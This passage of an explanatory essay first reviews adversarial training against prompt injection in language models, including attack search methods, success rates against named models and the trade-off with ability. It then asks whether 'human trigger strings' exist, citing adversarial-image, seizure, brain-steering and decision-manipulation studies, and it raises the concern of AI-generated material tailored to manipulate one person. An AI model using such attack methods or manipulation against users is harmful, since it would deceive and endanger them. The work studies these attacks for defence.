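Going from five steps to ten improved security and reduced ability at all three places. With vectors between sentences, security rose by about one point, while the MMLU-Pro score fell from 45.2% to 25.9%. Training on plain text gave better security than any of the six vector experiments and left ability almost unchanged, which suggests that robustness doesn't have to greatly reduce ability.

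All the trained models in the table used DPO and learned to give normal answers, so neither the loss function nor stock refusals can explain the difference. The most likely cause is the vectors themselves. Each extra step can move them further from the embeddings of real tokens, towards inputs that no text could produce. To handle these inputs, the model may have to change how it processes ordinary text as well. An optimised text injection can be just as hard to resist, but it consists of words the model can already process. Chen and colleagues don't test this explanation, but someone could by measuring how far the vectors moved and checking whether that distance predicts the loss of ability.

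Training on vectors can do less damage than this: CAT lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by about 3 points. CAT limits how far each embedding can move, whereas in Chen and colleagues' experiments the only apparent limit was the number and size of the steps. CAT's two-part loss also trains the model on normal prompts, whereas every training example in Chen and colleagues' experiments contained an injection. Either difference could explain why CAT does less damage.

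### Costs in computing and time

Even when a model keeps its abilities, finding attacks to train it on takes computing time. SecPO's search tested about 4.6 million injections across 19,157 training examples. Training Llama with the search took 288 processor-hours, while training the larger Qwen model on the saved injections took 56. Tsipras and colleagues, citing earlier work on image classifiers, note that robust training may also need more data.

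The defences also raised the average cost of a successful attack on the agent, from $0.88 with no defence to $5.92 with Meta-SecAlign and $34.90 with SecPO.

A developer can also use more computation when the model answers, instead of during training. OpenAI reported in January 2025 that many attacks on its reasoning models succeeded less often when the models did more computation before answering, without any adversarial training. This wouldn't reduce the model's abilities, and might well improve them, but every answer would take longer and cost users more, whereas a developer pays for training once.

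Later results suggest that reasoning alone isn't a dependable defence against prompt injection. Chen and colleagues tested the undefended Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning improved its MMLU-Pro score from 84.8% to 86.1%, but the success rate of fixed injections hardly changed, from 26.9% to 26.7% on one benchmark and from 50.8% to 52.4% on another. They didn't vary the length of the reasoning, so reasoning for much longer might still help.

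Attackers who could try up to 800 injections per task also succeeded against some models that reason at length. They broke Gemini 3 Pro on every task with its reasoning set to high, and GPT-5.5 on only 11.3% of tasks with its reasoning set to medium. The two models differ in much more than reasoning, but the high setting clearly didn't protect Gemini.

Reasoning models can still benefit from training on strong attacks. When Chen and colleagues used their saved injections in SecOPD, another team's defence for reasoning models, the injection success rate on the harder benchmark fell from 48.4% to 15.5%, and the MMLU-Pro score stayed at about 86%.

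## What a human trigger string would be

The trigger strings described so far work on artificial networks. People also learn from a limited range of experience and then meet things outside it, so some image, sound or phrase might derail a person in a similar way. Whether such a trigger exists depends on how strictly we define it. Every optical illusion qualifies if any mistake about an odd picture counts, but there is no known picture that makes most people who see it stop functioning.

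### A strict definition

In the strict sense, a human trigger string is a stimulus that meets five conditions:

- It is short enough to take in within about ten seconds.
- It is the same for everyone and needs no preparation.
- It works through its pattern. If someone scrambles the pattern but keeps the loudness, brightness and length the same, the effect disappears.
- It doesn't work by giving people a reason. The effect remains even if they know that the stimulus is meaningless or untrue.
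- It makes most people stop behaving coherently, or do a particular thing they wouldn't otherwise have done.

The ten-second limit is arbitrary, but without one a whole education would count. To check the last condition, an experimenter could show the stimulus to one randomly chosen group and a scrambled version to another. If 60% of the first group and 5% of the second dropped their cups, the pattern would account for the 55-percentage-point difference.

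Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, apply a different definition to people, the one that researchers use for image classifiers. Let *f*(*i*) be the observer's answer to an image *i*. The image is vulnerable if, for a wrong answer *t* chosen in advance, there is a change δ such that

f(i + δ) = t, and no pixel changes by more than ε

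With ε at 1% of the range from black to white, a standard network labelled a photograph of bananas as a baseball, a power drill or a crocodile, depending on the change. Wichmann and Geirhos's "crocodile conjecture" is that no change this small could make a person see a crocodile, because people rely heavily on shape, which tiny changes hardly affect. To refute it, someone would have to make people choose "crocodile" over "banana" after looking straight at the image for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that subtle alterations can influence people's choices, but this effect is much weaker.

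Human trigger strings could exist even if the crocodile conjecture is true, because they don't have to be tiny changes to an arbitrary picture. And a person who mistook bananas for a crocodile would have made a strange error but could otherwise function normally.

### Weaker versions

A stimulus might work only on some people, only for a moment, or only on perception. Optical illusions affect only perception. Most people see them, the exact pattern matters, and the effect often remains after someone has measured the lines and found them equal, but the person can still behave coherently. Wichmann and Geirhos don't count illusions as adversarial examples, because each illusion needs a particular arrangement of shapes, while an attacker can start from any image. That is a good reason under their definition, but it doesn't distinguish illusions from trigger strings, which are also particular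 arrangements.

Another version would work on only one person. In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) described a fear that AI will generate video, audio and text aimed at one person's brain. Such material would not be fixed and might not be short, but it could be more dangerous than a universal phrase because the AI could adapt it to the person's responses.

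### Testing the definition on cases

A shouted "Look out!" makes most people flinch or stop, partly because it is loud and sudden and partly because it gives them a reason to stop. A scrambled recording of the shout would still be loud and sudden. The same warning whispered in a language the listeners didn't know would probably do nothing.

News that their child has died can leave a parent unable to function for months, but only if they believe it. Any wording in any language they understand would have much the same effect, while a stranger who read the same words would be far less affected. The parent is reacting to what the news means, just as a model gives different answers to different questions, so the sentence isn't a trigger string.

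A hypnotist's cue comes closer, since the word gives the volunteer no reason to close their eyes. But like a planted trigger, it works only after preparation, and it doesn't work on everyone the hypnotist has prepared.

Slogans are harder to classify. A slogan makes a claim, but its rhyme or rhythm may also influence people. An experimenter could separate the two effects by comparing the slogan with a version that makes the same claim without the rhyme. Any effect that disappeared would have come from the rhyme. If the rhyme won over an extra 3% of listeners, the slogan would be a weak trigger string.

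A dazzling light stops most people by force, since any pattern of the same brightness would do the same. A flickering light that causes a seizure depends on timing, and a steady light of the same average brightness wouldn't cause one. Flicker affects few people, so it meets only a weaker definition of a human trigger string, even though the effect is severe.

### The argument that such stimuli must exist

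There is a simple argument that people must have trigger strings of some kind:

1. The brain is a finite learned system.
2. Every learned system fails on some inputs outside its experience.
3. Therefore some input makes the brain fail.

People have made similar arguments about human values. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes an essay that compares a person to a badly designed AI, which is "safe" only in that it has passed tests on a very narrow range of inputs.

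The brain is finite, but only partly learned. Wichmann and Geirhos point out that people are born with a highly structured brain. Evolution produced that structure, and animals that collapsed at the sight of a common pattern would have left few descendants. This is a reason to expect few failures on patterns that occur in nature, but evolution gives little protection against patterns that have never occurred there.

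The argument also treats a person as a fixed function from inputs to responses. A language model with the same weights and the same text gives essentially the same probabilities every time. Human perception is partly random and depends on what came before, as Wichmann and Geirhos note, so a response depends on both the stimulus *s* and the state of the brain *b*. At most, the argument shows that

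for every b, there is an s that makes the brain fail

but a trigger string requires that

there is an s that makes the brain fail for most b

Even if every person had a trigger string, the same string would not necessarily work on most people. This problem also arises in practice with language models, where strings found on one model often fail on another.

The claim that every learned system fails somewhere is a generalisation from many examples, not a theorem. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cites work that found the same weakness in decision trees and several other methods that don't use neural networks. *ironing out the squiggles* describes the "Adversarial Spheres" experiment, in which a network made no errors on 10 million samples but still got other inputs wrong. So a person could go through life without ever collapsing at a picture and still be vulnerable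 to one. But Yang and colleagues proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when the classes are far enough apart, so failure isn't mathematically inevitable in every task.

Human perception does fail outside its usual range. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* argues that illusions and adversarial examples both use inputs unlike natural ones, and that illusions exploit processes that normally make perception more accurate. *optical illusions are out of distribution errors* suggests something similar, though one commenter there wasn't fully convinced that illusions are adversarial.

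However, illusions are evidence only for mild failures, such as misjudging a shade of grey, and not for complete collapse. An unfamiliar input isn't enough to cause a serious failure. Television static looks nothing like a natural scene, but people just see it as static. People also have checks that a language model's basic generation loop lacks. Someone confused by a picture can look again, touch the object, or work out that they must be mistaken. These checks can fail, even several at once, but a stimulus would have to get past all of them to derail a person.

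### From "some input" to a short phrase

Even if some input makes the brain fail, it may be something like a year of isolation, which is too long to call a string. Length matters for models too. Bhargava and colleagues proved that in a single attention layer, the rest of the text can outweigh a string that is too short.

Whether any short stimulus works depends on how rare such stimuli are:

expected number that work = (number of possible stimuli) × (share that work)

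A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10⁴³ ten-word phrases. About 1,000 of them would derail people if the share that did so were one in 10⁴⁰, but there would probably be none if it were one in 10⁵⁰. The existence argument doesn't estimate this share, so we can't use it to judge which case is more likely.

People would be very unlikely to come across one of those 1,000 phrases by chance. If eight billion people each heard a new random phrase every second for a century, they would hear about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ phrases, and the chance that even one of them worked would be about 1 in 4 × 10²⁰. So the fact that nobody has come across such a phrase is almost no evidence that phrases this rare don't exist. It is much better evidence against common ones, at least among phrases that resemble normal speech, because we would know if one ordinary sentence in a billion made listeners collapse.

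A search can do far better than chance if near misses have some effect, as they did in Rando and Vaiter's search for junk strings. A human trigger phrase might cause a little confusion when only half its words are right, and a searcher could then improve it step by step. If it did nothing until every word was right, it would be as hard to find as a long password.

### Record players and deadly images

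*Contracrostipunctus*, a dialogue in Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, describes a way to construct the harmful input instead of searching for it. The Crab buys a record player that can supposedly reproduce any sound. The Tortoise gets its design from the manufacturer, works out which sounds would shake it to pieces, and records them. The same method destroys the Crab's next record player. A low-fidelity player that couldn't produce those sounds would survive, so here too, robustness means giving up some ability, but the Crab wants a perfect machine. He then orders Record Player Omega, which scans each record and rebuilds itself before playing a dangerous one, though the Tortoise hints that even this isn't enough.

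The dialogue illustrates the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic, and whose rules a computer could check, leaves some true statements unprovable. David Langford took up the idea in "BLIT" (1988), a short story about images that kill anyone who sees them clearly. In *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?*, Langford explains that the story combined Hofstadter's account of Gödel with the flaws of pattern-recognition software "in a blaze of implausibility". Langford's later story *comp.basilisk FAQ* states the premise directly, describing the mind as a deterministic formal system that crashes when it encounters a thought it can't think. In Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash* (1992), an image made of binary code harms programmers because they have learned to read such code, so it is closer to a trigger string that works only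 on some people.

Gödel's theorem doesn't support these stories. A formal system that contains an unprovable statement just lacks a proof of it and doesn't crash. A program that searched for a proof might run forever, but a person who can't decide whether "this sentence is false" is true gets bored and does something else. People are also more like the low-fidelity record player, since they can ignore or misunderstand an input instead of processing it perfectly.

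### Searching a person and searching a model

The Tortoise succeeds because the manufacturer provides the design. An attacker with an open-weight model has something similar, but nobody has a complete design for a brain. This makes human trigger strings harder to find, but it doesn't make people less vulnerable to them. Other differences between people and models could affect the vulnerability itself:

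| | Open-weight language model | Person | What the difference affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A program can compute it | Not available | Discovery |
| Speed | About 26,000 tests in two minutes in one search | 24 tests in two minutes, at five seconds each | Discovery |
| Copies | Identical | Everyone is different | Both |
| Memory | A reset removes all trace of earlier tests | Earlier tests can change later responses | Both |
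| Repeated tests | Essentially the same probabilities | Responses vary | Both |
| Attention | The model processes the whole input | The person can look away | Mostly vulnerability |

At five seconds per test, 26,000 tests on one person would take about 36 hours without a break. The variation in people's responses is an even bigger obstacle. Suppose a small change to a phrase raises the chance of some response from 50% to 51%. A program can read that change directly from a model's probabilities, but an experimenter testing people would need about 39,000 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. At five seconds per trial, that comparison would take about 109 hours, and a search needs thousands of them.

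An attacker could get around some of these limits by testing many people at once. Social media companies already observe how millions of people respond to content. Sohl-Dickstein calls Twitter's feed a "dead stupid ML algorithm" that only rearranges existing content, and a program that generated new content could try far more possibilities. An attacker could also search for a trigger using a substitute for people, then test the result on people. The *‘adversarial examples (human)’ directory* on the writer Gwern Branwen's website lists research that uses models of people or recordings from neurons in this way.

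The differences that affect vulnerability protect people only partially. Looking away helps against a stimulus that takes several seconds to work, but not against one that works in a fifth of a second. Differences between people make a phrase that works on everyone less likely, but they don't protect anyone from material made for them personally. Memory can reduce or increase vulnerability, because a person may get used to a stimulus or become more sensitive to it.

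Researchers could estimate how much the search conditions matter by searching for strings that derail a language model under the limits they would face with a human subject. Rando and Vaiter have already done part of this with a search that used no gradient, and it still reached most of its targets. The lack of a gradient therefore can't by itself explain why nobody has found a human trigger string. But their program could still read the exact loss after every change and test the same model each time. A closer comparison would hide the probabilities, add random variation to the responses, and switch to a different model after every few tests. If the search still found strings that worked on most of the models, that would be evidence that people are less vulnerable than models, not just harder to experiment on.

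## What experiments on people show

Researchers haven't reported a human trigger string in the strict sense, meaning a short, fixed stimulus that derails most people through its pattern alone. They have found weaker effects on perception, brain activity and choices, and flashing light can cause seizures in a small minority of people. In several experiments, researchers searched for a stimulus that changes an artificial network's response, then tried it on people.

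### Pictures seen for less than a tenth of a second

People who get only a glimpse of a picture make some of the same mistakes as image classifiers. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, because a change that fools many models is more likely to fool another one, or perhaps a person. They also passed the networks' input through a filter that blurs the outer parts of an image, as the eye does. The changes moved colour values by up to 32 on a scale from 0 to 255. People can see such changes, but with enough time they generally still name the picture correctly.

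The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of black-and-white patterns that interrupts further processing of the picture. They then chose between two answers, such as cat or dog.

Altered pictures might just be harder to make out, so the researchers also applied the same pattern of changes upside down, which hardly affected networks. Accuracy was lower with the upright pattern than with the flipped one for 22 of 35 participants judging cats and dogs, 23 of 32 judging broccoli and cabbage, and 16 of 24 judging spiders and snakes. In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might have to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog after the researchers had altered the picture towards "dog". They chose the intended answer more than half the time, so the pattern carried some information about a particular category.

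In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported that people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher on the altered pictures than on those with the flipped pattern. When 50 other people had unlimited time to tell the cats from the dogs, they were wrong on 13.5% of the altered pictures and 8.9% of those with the flipped pattern. Part of the original effect may therefore have come from changes that hid useful parts of the picture, which could happen even if people and networks don't share a weakness.

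The effect is at most a momentary bias in perception. Elsayed and colleagues suggest the brain may correct such errors through feedback from later stages of processing, which their networks lacked. Alternatively, people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable, but to pictures that researchers can't find with this kind of network.

### Nearly identical pictures and no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then ran three experiments with smaller changes and no time limit, each with about 390 people recruited online. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and picked the one that looked more like a given object. For example, they might be asked which of two versions of an omelette photograph looked more like a cat.

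In one of these experiments, the researchers altered one version of a picture towards a category such as "cat" and the other towards a different one, such as "truck". Participants tended to choose the first version when asked about cats and the second when asked about trucks, so they can't have been just picking the more distorted picture. Averaged over four sizes of change, they chose the intended picture 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With the smallest change, 2 out of 255, they chose it 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A network that wasn't used to make the changes chose it 85.3% of the time.

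A bias of two points is so small that an experimenter testing one person would need about 4,900 choices to have an 80% chance of detecting it. It also appeared in a task that gave participants little other basis for choosing, since neither picture of an omelette looks much like a cat. When participants had to name a single altered picture, they made relatively few errors, even when the picture had the largest change, 16 on a 255-point scale.

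Veerabadran and colleagues point out that an effect too weak to matter for one person could still be reliable across a large population. But they tested only categories like cats and bottles, and they leave open whether such changes could also make someone in a photograph look more trustworthy.

Two different types of network produced changes that influenced people, including one type whose design is not based on the visual system. The researchers conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images, which fits Ilyas and colleagues' view that adversarial changes contain real features of the target category. The researchers suggest that people rely on these features less than networks do because human vision develops from richer experience, serves many purposes besides naming objects, and represents scenes in three dimensions.

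### Guessing the machine's answer

People agree with a fooled network much more often when the experiment asks them to guess the network's label. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 200 people 48 odd patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". For each pattern, people chose between the network's label and a random label from another pattern. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

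Participants still agreed with the network to some extent in harder tests. When they could choose from all 48 labels, the network's label was among their five most popular choices for 63% of the patterns, compared with 10.4% by chance. In another version, the instructions were simply "What is this?", with no mention of a machine, and 90% of participants still agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

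But someone who has to choose a label for a golden blob and picks "bagel" hasn't been fooled. In a later experiment, people looked at altered handwritten digits and guessed how the machine had classified them. They were often right, although they would normally have read the digits correctly. So these experiments are evidence that people can notice what caused a machine's error, and very weak evidence that the same thing misleads people.

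Agreement between people and networks may also depend on the details of the task. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, ran five experiments that varied the images and the available answers. Participants seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, and agreement fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for this and other details. People seldom chose the networks' label, even for images that several networks labelled the same way with high confidence.

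### Robust networks find changes that work on people

The largest effects on human perception come from networks that had already gone through adversarial training. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used such networks to alter photographs and limited the total change to 30, measured as

size = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_D²)

Each δ is the change in one colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, and *D* is the number of values in the image, 150,528. By this measure, two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130, and random changes of up to 30 hardly affect what people see.

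The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and participants then picked one of nine animal categories. When the changes came from an ordinary network, people nearly always still saw the original animal. When they came from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers did not match the original. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, within the same limit, had no effect.

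| Study | Participants | Viewing time | Largest change to a colour value | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 38 | 63–71 ms | 12.5% of the range | 4 to 9 points more errors |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest change | about 390 | Unlimited | 0.8% | 52% chose the intended picture (chance 50%) |
| Gaziv and colleagues | 119 | 200 ms | No separate limit; 7.7% if spread evenly | 60% chose the intended animal (chance 11%) |

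The difference between the two kinds of network suggests that training a network to resist attacks made its remaining failures more like ours. Once adversarial training has stopped a network from relying on fragile features, an attacker has to alter something more substantial to change its answer, and apparently this is often something people rely on too.

A robust network is therefore also a better substitute for a person for anyone searching for images that influence people. Searches using networks trained against changes of up to 3 found more effective images than searches using networks trained against changes of up to 1, but raising the limit to 10 brought no further improvement. Misleading people took changes about twice as large as misleading the networks to the same degree.

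The result doesn't refute Wichmann and Geirhos's crocodile conjecture, which concerns changes of at most 1% to any colour value. On images of this size, such changes add up to at most 3.9 by the measure above, far below the limit of 30.

The participants also may not have made a mistake. If the changes draw a faint beak and feathers over a dog, "bird" may be a reasonable description of the new picture. The disruption was about the same whether people saw the picture for 100 or 800 milliseconds, which is what we would expect if it really did look like something else. The experiment is strong evidence that small, carefully chosen changes can redirect perception, but each photograph needed its own pattern of changes, and the participants could still do the task normally.

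Robust networks also don't see as people do in general. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) tested four of the most robust image classifiers on pictures designed to make them disagree. People largely agreed with one another about what the pictures showed, but each network mostly matched them no more often than chance. Such pictures make high agreement with people difficult, because two networks that disagree can't both match people's answer. But a network with human-like categories should still have matched people consistently, and these didn't.

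Other recent work applies the same approach to brain activity and to differences between people. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) describes how small changes to images can steer the activity of groups of neurons in high-level visual areas. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generates pictures near the border between two of a network's categories, where people are likely to disagree. It uses these pictures to study and manipulate the disagreements. This second study is more relevant to triggers made for one person than to universal ones, since a picture on which two people differ can't have the same effect on both.

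### Flashing light and seizures

Photosensitive epilepsy is the clearest case of a short stimulus that makes a person stop functioning. It is a form of reflex epilepsy, in which a particular sensation or activity reliably sets off seizures. *Visually sensitive seizures* (Fisher, Acharya and colleagues, 2022) reports that flashes, patterns or colour changes can cause seizures in up to 1 in 4,000 people. Flashes at 15 to 20 per second are the most dangerous, but rates from about 3 to 60 per second carry some risk. Patterns that don't move can also cause seizures in some people. In an early case, a boy had seizures when he looked at striped curtains or his father's tie.

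*International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* (Jordan and Vanderheiden, 2024) explains that a stimulus causes a seizure only if it excites enough neurons in the visual cortex and makes them fire in rhythm. A flash that covers more of the screen activates more of the cortex, so area matters as well as brightness and timing. In people with photosensitive epilepsy, the processes that normally stop large groups of neurons from synchronising may not work properly.

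The best-known incident took place in Japan in December 1997, when an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* alternated large areas of red and blue about 12 times a second for four seconds. Hospitals saw 685 of the estimated 7 million children watching, or about one in 10,000. An official report found that over 10% of all viewers reported some symptom, such as headache or dizziness, though worry and news coverage may have contributed to that number. *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings* reports that 76% of the cases were first seizures, so most of those affected had no reason to avoid the programme.

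Those four seconds of video left the great majority of viewers unharmed, so they are evidence only that a trigger can work on some people.

*The human photosensitive epilepsy model for clinical proof‐of‐principle trials* describes how doctors can use flashing light to produce abnormal brain activity in a photosensitive patient repeatedly and reliably, usually without causing a convulsion.

The sensitivity peaks between the ages of 7 and 19 and is more common in girls, according to *Pediatric epilepsy in the screen society* (Gómez-Galán, Marchese and Vetri, 2026). *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* (Gasparini, Dainelli and colleagues, 2025) describes two girls, aged 9 and 10, who had absence seizures (brief lapses of awareness) because of a popular pen with a flashing red light rather than a screen.

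People have also used flashing images to attack others. In 2008, attackers posted flashing animations on the Epilepsy Foundation's online forums, and others later targeted epilepsy charities on Twitter. The journalist Kurt Eichenwald had a seizure after opening a message with a flashing image. Looking away doesn't reliably prevent harm. Jordan and Vanderheiden calculate that people take at least 160 milliseconds to react, by which time they may have seen nine frames of a video.

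Section 183 of the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 makes it an offence to send or post flashing content intending to harm someone with epilepsy. Broadcasting and web guidelines also limit flashing, and software can check videos against them. According to one model, only 0.1% of the people who respond to the most provocative flicker would remain at risk if content followed the British guidelines of 2001. Filtering works better for flashing content than for language model inputs because the dangerous properties of flashing are known and easy to measure, while a GCG string has no equivalent of a flash rate that a developer could limit.

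Reading can cause seizures too, in a rare condition called reading epilepsy. The person's jaw typically begins to twitch after they have been reading for a while, often aloud, and a general convulsion can follow if they continue. These seizures come from reading itself rather than from a particular phrase, so they are poor evidence for a verbal trigger string, even one that works on only a few people.

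### Sentences that raise or lower brain activity

Researchers have also used a language model to find sentences that strongly change activity in the brain's language network, a set of regions mostly on the left side that respond when people read, listen or speak (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024, *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*).

Five people first read 1,000 six-word sentences in a scanner that measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity. GPT2-XL, an early OpenAI model, computed an internal vector for each sentence, and the researchers fitted a weighted sum of the vector's entries to predict the brain's response. For sentences left out of the fitting, the correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.38. Because the measurements were noisy, even a perfect model would have reached only about 0.56.

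They then used the formula to rank about 1.8 million sentences from books, websites and other sources. They picked 250 that should produce the strongest response and 250 that should produce the weakest. They showed these to three new people, mixed in with the original 1,000. The sentences picked for a strong response included "Turin loves me not, nor will." and those picked for a weak response included "We were sitting on the couch."

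| Experiment | New participants | High-response sentences, compared with ordinary ones | Low-response sentences, compared with ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences in mixed order | 3 | 85.7% higher | 97.5% lower |
| Sentences grouped by type | 4 | 12.9% higher | 56.6% lower |

The effect went in the same direction in both experiments, but its size varied too much for either set of percentages to be a good estimate of how strongly a sentence can affect the brain. Three or four participants are also too few to show how much people differ. Still, the sentences worked on people who hadn't contributed to the formula, which is a form of transfer.

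However, the participants didn't become confused or lose the ability to read, and the study doesn't report any effect on their behaviour. The sentences that produced the lowest response were ordinary and easy to read. Those that produced the highest were more surprising or less well formed, so they probably required more processing in the network. The study supports the idea that someone can choose text to influence a particular brain response, which is a much weaker claim than that a phrase can derail a reader.

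In a smaller test with two people, Tuckute and colleagues started from random sentences and used gradients to change them, much as GCG does. The sentences designed to raise brain activity raised it by 57%, but those designed to lower it did not. Many of the new sentences read more like lists of words, and the formula used to predict brain activity had not been fitted to such text. The search for sentences that lower activity probably found text for which the formula's predictions were wrong. Any search that uses a substitute for a person has this problem, because the substitute becomes less reliable as the search moves away from ordinary stimuli.

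### Repeated words and delayed voices

A person who keeps repeating a word usually finds that it starts to sound like a meaningless noise, an effect psychologists call semantic satiation. Repetition also disrupted ChatGPT, which drifted into unrelated text after repeating a word many times. But a person notices the change, can stop whenever they like, and doesn't begin to recite other material.

The mechanisms appear to differ as well. In experiments by Tian and Huber in 2010, people judged whether words belonged to a category. Their answers gradually slowed when the same category label, such as "fruit", was repeated, but not when different members of the category replaced the label. Tian and Huber concluded that repetition weakens the link between a word and its meaning but leaves the meaning itself available. In LLaMA-2, by contrast, an early layer processes the repeated copies as if they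 were the first token of the text, regardless of the word's meaning. Semantic satiation is therefore hardly any evidence that people share this weakness.

Delayed auditory feedback disrupts behaviour more clearly. When people hear their own voice through headphones about a fifth of a second late, many slow down, stretch their vowels and repeat syllables. In 2012, Kazutaka Kurihara and Koji Tsukada built the SpeechJammer, a device that records someone from a distance and plays their words back to them with a delay.

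This comes fairly close to the strict definition. It works within seconds, needs no preparation, and affects many people even if they know how it works. The timing matters, because hearing one's own voice at the same volume without a delay is normal. But the sound has to come from the speaker's own words as they say them, so no fixed recording would work. The effect also ends when the playback stops, and the person can escape it by not talking.

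Speakers and language models both use their own output to produce what comes next, and both can start repeating themselves when something goes wrong. As far as we know, they aren't much more alike than that. The speaker hears the correct words, but at the wrong time, whereas a model receives its earlier tokens exactly as it produced them.

### Sentences that only seem to make sense

"More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine to most English speakers at first. It has no sensible literal meaning, because "more people" calls for a comparison with another number of people, and "than I have" doesn't give one. Many readers accept the sentence and then struggle to explain what it says.

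Linguists call this a comparative illusion. Wellwood and colleagues reported in 2018 that people find such sentences more acceptable when they describe something a person can do repeatedly, such as travelling to Russia, than when they describe something a person normally does once, such as graduating from high school. This suggests that readers partly reinterpret the sentence as a comparison of how often things happened, roughly "people have been to Russia more than I have".

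Grammatical illusions are the closest thing in this group to a literal string. The sentence is nine words long and the same for everyone, and its effect depends on the exact wording. The failure is very mild, because readers only overlook a problem that they can usually see on a second reading. Like an optical illusion, the sentence affects only perception or understanding. Language models may accept the same sentence, but this alone wouldn't show that they process it the way people do, since a model could have learned the response from human writing.

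### Steering choices

Artificial opponents can also learn to steer people's decisions over many steps. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, first trained a network to predict what people would do in a simple game. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the adversary, to influence the first network's choices, because training it directly on people would take far too many trials. The adversary then played against new people.

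In the first game, players repeatedly chose between two squares, and a smiling face appeared when they won a cent. The adversary decided in advance which squares would pay on each turn. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it couldn't make one pay more often than the other. It still got 157 people to choose its target square 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they had shown no preference.

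Simulations indicate that the adversary did this by assigning rewards to the preferred square when the player was likely to choose it, and using up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to see them. If a player tended to switch back after an unrewarded choice of the other square, the adversary placed that square's reward on the next turn, after the player had left it.

These tactics depended on how people learn. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against a standard learning algorithm, and it got the algorithm to choose the intended square 73.4% of the time. When they used the same adversary against the network that imitated people, the network chose the intended square only 58.1% of the time. As with trigger strings, an attack that worked well on one learner transferred poorly to another.

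In the second game, people had to press a key when they saw one shape and do nothing when they saw another, rarer shape. The adversary changed only the order of the shapes and did not see the player's responses. The 139 participants made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 turns, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. This game is the closest to a trigger string, because the pattern of shapes causes errors without giving the player a reason to make them. But about two extra errors in 350 turns is a small effect, and the sequence is far too long to meet a ten-second definition.

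The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, a player received 20 units of money and could send some to the adversary. The experimenter tripled the amount, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings began with generous repayments, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a partner that made random repayments. An adversary trained instead to make the outcome fair reduced the gap between its earnings and those of 155 other players.

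People in the first and third games were responding sensibly to misleading evidence. A square that has often rewarded players is worth choosing again, and a partner who has repaid generously is worth trusting a little more. The adversary exploited these habits by controlling what the players saw. This supports the concern about material that adapts to one person. Such tactics may well be more dangerous in practice than a fixed phrase, but they work by giving people reasons for their choices.

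### How many people respond to hypnosis

Hypnosis is the most familiar example of words supposedly controlling a person. Researchers measure responsiveness to hypnosis with standard scales, which count how many of about a dozen suggestions someone follows. Roughly 10% to 15% of people follow nearly all of them, a similar share follow hardly any, and most fall somewhere in between. Responsiveness is fairly stable over time. When researchers retested a group of former Stanford students after 25 years, the new scores correlated with the originals at about 0.7.

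Most people respond to suggestions that produce small, harmless movements, but only a minority respond to those that strongly change experience. In Ernest Hilgard's tests at Stanford in the 1960s, about nine in ten people responded to the suggestion that an outstretched hand was becoming heavy and sinking. Only about one in ten responded to a suggestion that they would not see an object in front of them.

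A hypnotic session also takes much longer than ten seconds, and the participant usually has to cooperate. Many people respond to the same suggestions almost as well without the hypnotic introduction, so the hypnotist's control can't come from the particular words of the introduction. A suggestion that someone's hand is growing heavy works only if they understand it, whereas a GCG string can work on a model even though nobody can read it.
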